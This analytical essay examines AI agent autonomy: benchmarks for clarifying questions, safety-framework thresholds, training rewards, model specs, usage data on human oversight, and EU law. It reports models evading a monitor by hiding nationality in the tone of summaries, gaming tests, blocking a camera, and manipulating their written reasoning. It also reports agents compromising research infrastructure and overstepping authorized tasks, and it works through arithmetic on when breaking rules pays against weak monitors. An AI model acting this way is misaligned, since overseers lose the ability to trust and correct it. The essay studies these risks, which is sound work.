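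An unfinished task also scores the same as a wrong one. Agent A hands over 60 right results and 40 wrong ones, which probably look much alike. When nobody answers its questions, Agent B hands over 48 right results, 12 wrong ones and 40 open questions. If the benchmark deducted half a point for each wrong result, B would win by 42 to 40 without any help.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and used a language model to rewrite each one as a vague summary. Agents worked from the full description, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

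In the condition with questions, the instructions told agents that details were missing and required them to ask. All six models solved significantly more problems than with the summary alone, and the largest improvement was 74 percent. None matched its performance with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89 percent of that level, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 percent. The simulated user who answered the questions may have been more cooperative than a busy colleague.

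Without an explicit prompt to ask questions, however, the models almost never did. In a separate experiment, each agent received either a full description of a problem or a vague one and decided whether to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, even when the instructions said that questions were critical to success. Llama asked about nearly every problem, whether the description was clear or vague. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 82 percent of vague problems and only 3 percent of clear ones, but when the instructions only allowed questions, it failed to ask about 44 percent of the vague ones.

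These rates can be used to check whether the imagined reversal depends on perfect judgment about when to ask. The table below uses the same 100 tasks and success rates.

| Agent's habit | Score if nobody answers | Score if somebody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks, like Qwen 3 Coder | 60 | 60 |
| Asks about exactly the unclear tasks | 48 | 80 |
| Asks as Claude Sonnet 4 did with strong encouragement | 49 | 76 |
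| Asks as Claude Sonnet 4 did when merely allowed to | 49 | 71 |

The reversal holds, and it would also hold if answers only partly made up for the missing information, as they did in the experiment. If the strongly encouraged agent succeeded at 89 percent of its normal rate on the tasks it asks about, it would still score about 74.

Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 get similar scores on the standard benchmark, where task descriptions are complete and there is no user to ask. A company comparing only those scores couldn't tell that Claude asks good questions when encouraged and Qwen doesn't ask any. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to add a compulsory question stage to include Qwen in their main experiment. When the simulated user then told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them again.

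Asking more questions doesn't always help. When forced to ask questions, Qwen asked about six per problem, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but got hardly any more information. The Claude models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the context from some GDPval requests, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out what was missing.

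When a choice is minor, such as between two fonts, an agent can ask, wait a while and then guess if nobody answers. Agent B would then score 60 with nobody around and 80 with help, so it would never do worse than A. But when the choice is which of two databases to delete, an agent that keeps waiting is better, even though an unassisted test would still give it a lower score.

### The same ability as a warning sign

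AI laboratories use safety frameworks to set out which capabilities would require stronger precautions. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had "model autonomy" as one of its four risk categories. A model's risk in this category rose as it got better at acquiring resources, copying itself to other computers and doing AI research with little human instruction. OpenAI thus treated high autonomy as a reason to hold a model back, although its Charter aimed for "highly autonomous systems".

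OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. It kept AI self-improvement as a closely tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of risks that needed more research. A model reaches the new "high" threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. An assistant can need plenty of direction, so a model could cross this threshold without being able to work alone. The "critical" threshold is closer to the dropped category, since one way to reach it is to fully automate AI research. The other is to achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, however many people are involved.

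Anthropic's policy has changed in a similar way. Its 2024 version set a threshold based on unassisted work: AI that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A later threshold is based on how much AI speeds up overall progress. Naam describes it as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace, and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic said it would soon reach that point.

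A forecast gives a company time to prepare before a dangerous model exists, but no benchmark result can confirm or refute it, so outsiders need to see the company's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data. According to Newsroom America's summary, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen all of it were quite uncertain.

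### An agent that needs one easy approval

Feng and colleagues object to thresholds based on what an agent can do autonomously. They imagine two agents trying to earn money, one at level 5 on their autonomy scale that succeeds alone and one at level 4 that would succeed only if its user gave a simple approval. A test that records only success or failure rates the first as more dangerous. Feng and colleagues argue that the risks are similar because the approval is so easy to get. They criticize Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks on these grounds.

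If a laboratory set its safety threshold at 50 tasks out of 100, agent A would cross it with 60 and agent B would not with 48, even though B can complete 80 when someone answers its questions. The unassisted test would make the more capable agent look safer. The same problem arises with OpenAI's research agents, because their successes on longer tasks often included an intervention. A test that counted all of those successes as failures would miss much of what the agents contribute to research.

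How far the objection holds depends on who gives the approval. A criminal who asks an agent to run a scam will approve every step, so requiring approval offers almost no protection against misuse. A reviewer who approves everything provides almost no protection either. But an approval step that an agent can't fake or skip is a real obstacle to it copying itself and escaping control, as long as the person would notice and refuse.

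Requiring a person's approval, even a careless one, limits how many copies of an agent can run. If 10,000 copies each need one minute of a person's time a day, approving their work takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. But a short script that clicks "yes" could replace those people. Unless something prevents this, a level 4 agent with such a script is, for most purposes, a level 5 agent.

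Testers could answer much of the objection by attaching such a script themselves. An agent that passes a dangerous threshold with automatic approvals should count as having passed it. When an agent asks questions that need real answers, the help is harder to simulate. For those cases, Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, which records how much help an agent needs to succeed. A laboratory would then have two results for the same agent. It should use the higher one to decide how well to guard the model and the lower one to decide whether the agent can work unsupervised.

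## Whether the goal shapes how models are trained

Having agents do tasks without help matters more if developers use those tasks for training as well as testing. An unassisted test only measures whether an agent can manage alone, but training on such tasks can teach the agent not to look for help.

An AGI definition could affect how agents behave by shaping how they are tested and trained. A laboratory that wants "highly autonomous systems" might design tests in which nobody helps the model, and its engineers might then reward models for finishing similar tasks. The models might learn from this to continue without consulting anyone. Each of these steps needs different evidence.

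| Link | Evidence that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Definition to benchmark | Designers who left people out because of the definition | GDPval measures "economically valuable" tasks, as in OpenAI's Charter, but this doesn't explain why nobody comments on drafts |
| Benchmark to reward | Training records with tasks and scoring rules like those in the benchmarks | Very little, because laboratories rarely publish their training tasks |
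| Reward to behavior | Experiments that change the reward and keep everything else the same | Several experiments, mostly on small models or simple tasks |

Leaving people out of a test doesn't require a goal of autonomy. METR, which is trying to detect dangerous systems rather than build them, also leaves people out of its tests.

### A reward for finishing

When a script scores an agent's repeated attempts at a task, the training algorithm typically compares each score with the average. It then makes the behavior in above-average attempts more likely and that in below-average attempts less likely.

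Suppose a task doesn't specify which of two files to change. The agent guesses on nine attempts out of ten, and 30 percent of its guesses succeed. On the tenth, it asks a question, nobody answers, and it scores 0. The average score is 0.27. Guessing scores 0.03 more than average and asking scores 0.27 less, so training makes questions rarer even though most guesses are wrong.

If an answer raises the success rate to 80 percent, the average reward becomes 0.35, and asking earns 0.45 more than the average. Engineers could also subtract a penalty from the reward for the time a person spends answering. Asking about the two files would still be worthwhile with any penalty below 0.5. On a clear task that the agent would complete 80 percent of the time anyway, even a tiny penalty would discourage the question, as it should. But if the engineers added a bonus for every question, the agent would learn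 to ask about clear tasks as well.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the engineers want an independent agent. Even if they want a humble assistant, they could train it not to ask questions just by using a script that scores finished work.

### Pressures that would exist anyway

Such scripts are cheap, which gives engineers a strong reason to use them. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model on whole conversations. They found it too expensive and impractical to have real people continue each one several times, so they used another language model to play the user.

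Customers push in the same direction, though they apparently want fewer interruptions, not necessarily less control. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* promoted GPT-5.4 in March 2026 as delivering "what you asked for with less back and forth". But the notes also advertise ways to stay in control. GPT-5.4 can show its plan at the start so that users can change its course partway through, and OpenAI described its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as an agent that people can actively steer while it works.

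Competition strengthens both pressures, since a company may lose customers if its agent asks more questions than its rivals' agents do. A company that had never defined AGI would face the same incentives.

Older chatbots also rarely asked questions, even though they mostly worked with a person. Wu and colleagues blame training methods that reward each response separately, usually according to how helpful a person finds it or how highly a model of people's preferences scores it. A complete answer based on a wrong assumption can look more helpful than a question.

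Comparisons between companies provide only weak evidence about the effect of definitions. When Wu and colleagues tested models on ambiguous questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification 15 percent of the time and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so 16 percent of the time. One might expect OpenAI's models to ask less than other companies' models if the Charter's wording had a large effect. The similar rates suggest a cause the companies share, such as the training method.

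On the other hand, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was much better than Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder at asking about vague programming tasks in the *Ambig-SWE* experiments. Anthropic's chief executive had described the company's target as a system that asks for clarification "as necessary". The result fits the idea that stated goals shape training, but differences in the two companies' data, methods and customers could also explain it.

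There would be better evidence that the goal shapes training if a laboratory changed its goal and then changed its rewards while its customers still wanted the same things. OpenAI could be such a case, since it now says it wants an AI system that can do research under human supervision. But outsiders would need to know how OpenAI rewarded its agents before and after it stated this goal.

### Training that rewards questions

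The link from reward to behavior is much easier to test. Wu and colleagues, at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, trained Llama 3.1 8B to value a response by what it does for the rest of the conversation. For each candidate response, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns. The response's reward is the average, over these continuations, of

task success − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity.

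Another language model provides the rating. The penalty covers the text that users have to read and write, so a pointless question costs something.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but leaves out several details. One response guesses, and its code removes words that the user wanted to keep. Another response asks which method the user prefers and how to handle errors. A reward based only on immediate task success is zero for both responses, because the guess is wrong and the question doesn't complete the task. A reward for apparent helpfulness is higher for the guess. The question scores much higher only when the reward includes the next two or three turns.

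The resulting model, CollabLLM, did better than the original on three kinds of simulated conversation. It also did better than the original model when that model had instructions to ask questions.

| Model | Documents: similarity to target | Code: problems solved | Math: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 percent | 9.3 percent | 11.0 percent |
| Original, told to ask questions | 35.0 percent | 11.0 percent | 12.5 percent |
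| CollabLLM | 36.8 percent | 13.0 percent | 16.5 percent |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement in task performance of 18.5 percent, but this is a relative gain over low scores. On code, it amounts to two more problems solved in every hundred. The measured gain in interactivity was larger, at 46.3 percent, but a language model rated interactivity and the training reward had included a similar rating, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

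A study with real people is more convincing. Wu and colleagues asked 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. It cut time by 15.6 percent compared with the model that had only been told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One participant complained of having to repeat information to CollabLLM, too.

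Its needless questions also showed up on a question-answering test that was not part of its training.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 percent | 96 percent |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 16 percent | 90 percent |
| CollabLLM | 53 percent | 72 percent |

CollabLLM asked a needless question about 28 percent of the clear inputs, compared with 10 percent for the original. If a needless question is as bad as a wrong guess, the extra questions are worthwhile only when at least a third of the inputs are ambiguous. If a wrong guess could delete a database, the extra questions would be worthwhile even if a much smaller share were ambiguous.

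Other researchers have trained models specifically to ask clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues cite STaR-GATE (2024) and work by Chen and colleagues (2024), who trained models on pairs of better and worse responses to recognize ambiguous requests and ask about them. Wu and colleagues object that these methods teach only one useful behavior, while a collaborator may also need to make suggestions or offer a draft.

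These experiments are good evidence that the reward affects how often a model asks. Wu and colleagues found that, on the document task, rewards that accounted for later turns consistently outperformed rewards that scored only the immediate response. But their model is small by current standards, and the conversations are far shorter than a day's work by a coding agent.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for help rather than permission. Its questions are rewarded because the answers improve the result, so this reward gives an agent that already knows how to finish the task no reason to wait for a person's approval.

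### Training that rewards approved steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which an agent learns a plan its overseers would reject if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for what it leads to later. If an early step disables a check and a later step gets more reward as a result, training reinforces both.

In MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, later rewards don't count toward earlier steps. The reward for each step is

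the immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer rates as sensible in advance. The overseer can be a person, another AI or a handwritten rule, as long as its estimate of how good a step is doesn't depend on what the step causes.

In the simplest of the three tests of MONA, an agent moves blocks around a grid. Pushing a block into a hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera is supposed to end the game once one block is in the hole, but the agent can obstruct the camera's view and push in two. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25, their total rewards are 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary training favors the cheat. Under MONA, the step that obstructs the camera reduces the reward by 0.01 and gets no share of the later reward, so the agent has no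 reason to take it unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

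In the other test, the model summarized loan applications and then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without this information, and the monitor almost never detected this. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as possible without using nationality.

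These comparisons are strong evidence that the training objective can produce or prevent a behavior, because both methods used the same feedback. But the settings are artificial. Gemini was already good at programming, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn an excellent plan if its overseer doesn't see the point of the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be very strong. In January 2025, before the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, they recommended more monitoring rather than training the systems of the time with MONA. They thought the risks it prevents were still limited. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints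 the expected answers.

The overseer's judgment is hard to replace with something that takes less work. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the simulated outcome of each step in the loan test, the hidden use of nationality came back. MONA therefore loses some of the appeal of automatic grading, although an AI overseer could reduce the human work required.

Training an agent with MONA gives people more influence over what it learns, but the agent could still work all night without supervision.

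### Written rules on oversight

Laboratories train their models to do more than finish tasks. They also publish descriptions of how the models should behave, and some of these directly contradict the proposed chain. In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec, including one that requires them to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy".

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent to stay within a scope that sets which subgoals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval, even when going beyond that scope seems to be in the user's interest. For example, an agent asked to book a trip to London first proposes a $4,000 limit and promises to finish within 24 hours. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must obey the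 same limits and stop when told.

OpenAI says in the document that confirming every step would often be impractical, and warns that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. It also prohibits models from pursuing goals of their own, including avoiding shutdown and accumulating resources. Even benefiting humanity, which is OpenAI's mission, shouldn't be a model's goal unless someone tells it to pursue that.

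OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that the revision added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

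In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For autonomy, the hard cases are those in which staying in scope means failing the task.

In its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to put "broad safety" ahead of its other values, including its ethics, when they conflict. This mainly means not undermining people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage, or try to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad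 values without knowing it. The behavior it asks for is close to corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it.

These documents show that a company can want very autonomous systems and still ask them to accept limits. They are weaker evidence about what the systems learn. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it, and a written rule affects training only if engineers turn it into examples or rewards.

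Even then, the reward for finishing a task can outweigh the penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose an agent can finish a task only by using a server it has no permission to touch. Finishing earns 1, and stopping to report the problem earns 0. A monitor catches one violation in ten, and the penalty is 5. Using the server earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, so the agent learns to break the rule. If stopping earned 0.6, the agent would learn to stop. But if the monitor later caught only one violation in twenty, using the server would earn 0.75 on average, and the agent would again learn to break the rule.

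Monitoring may well get worse in this way. Kahn reported that Pachocki considers one of OpenAI's main methods, reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, less and less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate this text or complete complex tasks without writing any. Limits that software enforces would depend less on what the model has learned. The 2025 Model Spec recommends recording each scope in a structured form, with fields for the allowed tools, maximum cost and deadline, partly so that the platform can enforce it.

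### A training pause and a shelved model

Two events in 2026 tested OpenAI's willingness to put safety ahead of speed. The first was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI says the pause did not halt all research. Some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused, and most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safety and security measures. The company also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. This requirement could change what models learn, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the rewards.

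The incident fits the proposed chain, because agents that learn to put finishing a task above all else may ignore boundaries. But the agents may instead have misunderstood what they were allowed to do, or weak security may have let them do something that earlier agents would also have done if they could. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need to know the agents' instructions and rewards, and whether similar agents with different rewards behaved differently in the same environment.

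The incident does show that OpenAI's written rules didn't prevent the behavior. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to act as if side effects are real, even if they are probably in a simulation or training. Outsiders also depend heavily on the company's account. Kahn reported that evidence had emerged of another incident involving OpenAI's agents, which the company had not disclosed.

OpenAI also moves quickly for reasons other than the Charter's wording. According to Kahn, Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against dangerous AI. He also argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

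In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI still released another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

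Shelving a flagship model is costly, so the decision is good evidence that whether a model stays within its authorized tasks affects whether OpenAI releases it. It is weaker evidence about training. A company can reject a trained model without changing the reward that made it overstep, and hope the next one does better. If engineers keep adjusting models until one passes, they may get a model that behaves well mainly in tests.

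The reported behavior isn't enough to identify its cause either. A reward for finishing tasks could have produced it, but so could flawed training data, or greater ability that gave the model more ways to overstep. Even if the reward caused it, engineers could have chosen that reward because it was inexpensive and customers wanted agents that finish the job. OpenAI would have to publish why it chose its rewards before anyone could trace the behavior to the words "highly autonomous".

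## Supervision of AI agents in practice and in law

AI companies rarely publish how they reward their agents in training, but there is better evidence on how closely people supervise the finished products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models from late 2025 and early 2026.

Some of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from the service that lets outside companies build their own agents on Claude. There the researchers sampled about a million single actions, such as running a command, but couldn't see how the actions fitted together. For privacy reasons they couldn't inspect the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

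### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code doesn't usually work alone for long. The median turn, measured from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

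Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Agents' longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so people's habits probably explain some of the growth. But short turns are weak evidence that people are holding an agent back, since small tasks such as fixing a typo don't need long ones.

Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Three interventions a session is still far from independent work, and OpenAI's researchers also intervened often on longer tasks.

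People changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approved everything automatically | About 20 percent (under 50 sessions) | Over 40 percent (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns they interrupted | About 5 percent (around 10 sessions) | About 9 percent |

Users who have to approve every command can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt the agent. If they let everything run, they have to step in to stop a bad command. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users replaced a gate with a switch. They gave fewer approvals but may have followed the work just as closely.

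Experienced users may also have watched Claude less closely. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, and experienced users may have longer turns. If their turns last twice as long, a rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns means that they interrupt slightly less often per minute of work. They may also attempt harder tasks that would need more correction from any user. And some interruptions have little to do with oversight. About 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help.

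The biggest gap in the data is that it omits the mistakes users missed. A log with no interruptions can come from an attentive user whose agent works well or from an absent user whose agent works badly.

People were involved in 87 percent of the actions that outside companies' agents took on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they use it. Occasional interruption may work much worse in medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

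Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11 percent. Anthropic calls these stops an important kind of oversight. They are better evidence that the model can recognize when it needs help than that humans are overseeing it, because the model decides when to stop and the researchers couldn't tell whether it chose the right moments.

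### Thirty products compared

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It uses Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, which runs from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes.

| Type of product | Number | Usual level of autonomy | People's part while it works |
|---|---|---|---|
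| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | Often replying after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Often little beyond approving risky steps, such as payments |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once running | Sometimes none, because an event such as a new email starts them |

A business may supervise an agent closely while setting it up and hardly at all afterward. The software company HubSpot, for example, requires approval for its agents' actions by default, but customers can let an agent act without approval when a change in their data triggers a task.

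Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which may discourage them from stopping an agent over a small problem.

Developers disclosed little about safety. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

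Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't run tests, so a product they list as having no stop button may have one that the documents don't mention. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. They also chose only products that could work with little oversight, so the index can't show how common such products are.

### Who approves an agent's actions

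An agent's default settings determine how much supervision it gets from users who don't change them. Anthropic launched an automatic approval mode for Claude Code in March 2026, but by default the agent still asked the user before every file change and command (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Five months later, the company made automatic approval the default for most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

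In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, but they still start in manual mode for organizations with the company's settings for U.S. health-privacy law.

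The old default gave people less control than it seemed to. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all of them. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. Approving one plan may therefore involve more judgment than approving dozens of single commands.

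Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

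Using both kinds of review would hardly have helped. The automatic reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those.

The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people let its agents run for longer. It says that teams and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more code changes. Its data from real use is consistent with the experiment's result. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

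The experiment is good evidence that an automatic reviewer can catch more dangerous commands than a bored person. People's own oversight may not have improved, however, because they now see and judge less of what the agent does. The reviewer looks for dangerous actions and may miss work that is harmless but not what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and if Bainbridge was right about lost skills, they will be less prepared to do it.

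OpenAI relies more on limits set in advance. According to its *Agent approvals & security* as of mid-2026, its coding agent, Codex, by default works freely in the user's current folder but has to ask before working outside it or using the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on a model recognizing each danger.

Codex sends its approval requests to the user by default, but the user can have a separate agent review them. OpenAI reports that with this option, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewing agent approves about 99 percent of requests. Claude Code's users approved a smaller share, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how good a reviewer is.

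### Instructions to keep working

Companies also publish sample instructions that developers can give to a model. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offered one for developers who wanted the model to act more autonomously: "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty".

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, still suggests telling the model to have a "bias towards action". But it also has a sample instruction to stop if the task changes significantly, the model is blocked, the user has to make a decision, or the next action would be destructive or irreversible. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear, so developers can use the sample instructions to make the model check with the user less often than it otherwise would.

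Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a sample prompt for unattended work that tells the model the user "is not watching in real time" and that asking for permission will block the work. For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling Claude to be "as persistent and autonomous as possible".

The same guide is much stricter about money. Under its sample instructions, Claude should prepare a payment but let a person release it, even if someone says they have already approved it. Anthropic warns that these instructions don't enforce anything, so it also recommends that a person approve every use of a tool that can move money.

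Developers can ignore these samples, but a default affects everyone who doesn't change it. Anthropic says auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". In February, the company had described those questions as a form of oversight.

Another design avoids some of this conflict by giving GPT-6.2 a tool that lets it ask a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

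OpenAI and Anthropic describe their long-term goals differently, yet their guides recommend much the same behavior. This suggests that customers' wish for uninterrupted work matters more than the wording of either goal. However, both goals include autonomy, so they may also contribute to the similarity.

### Sorting documents in a public office

A public authority has less freedom to experiment with these settings, because it must protect people's data and account for its decisions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) argues that designers working under such constraints should adjust autonomy and agency together, so that an agent can do less when people have less chance to correct its errors.

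In one of their examples, a public organization receives a steady stream of PDFs, emails and receipts. An agent has to work out which department is responsible for each item, summarize the item and email it there.

The designers first let the agent read case records through the organization's existing software but blocked any changes that were not part of sorting and sending. They then added two tools, one to extract text from documents and one to send email. One sub-agent summarized each item, and another explained the proposed choice of department in plain language so that people could audit it later.

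The designers then had to decide whether a person should approve each email. With a fixed checkpoint, an expert would review the classification, summary and explanation before anything went out. The designers dropped the checkpoint as the classifier became more accurate. The agent now sends most items by itself and refers one to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

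Suppose 1,000 items arrive in a day and the classifier gets 30 wrong. If 50 items, including 20 of the wrong ones, score below the confidence threshold, experts review those 50 instead of all 1,000. The other 10 wrong items score above the threshold, so they go to the wrong department without review.

Safin and Balta count sending an email as reversible because they rely on the recipients to notice such mistakes. Anthropic's study, by contrast, gave an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. A misdirected receipt probably does no harm, but if an email shows a colleague a stranger's medical record, the disclosure can't be undone. Safin and Balta don't report the system's error rate, so their example shows how designers can divide the work of oversight but not how well the division works.

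### Binding duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". This covers almost any degree of independence, so a developer can't avoid the Act just by supervising a system closely. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, context and level of autonomy, so greater autonomy is a reason for more oversight.

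Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. A coding agent that repairs a website would not normally be high-risk, but the same agent probably would be if an employer used it to screen job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight.

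The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so an agent that works alone could comply if people can monitor and interrupt it. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The definition has applied since February 2025, but the oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on amendments that delay them. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as elevators, it moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

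Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and should not require them to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in this position, but its experiment with testers suggests that compulsory approvals could add little safety. Anthropic's approach is harder to enforce, because a regulator can count approvals much more easily than it can establish whether anyone was really able to intervene.

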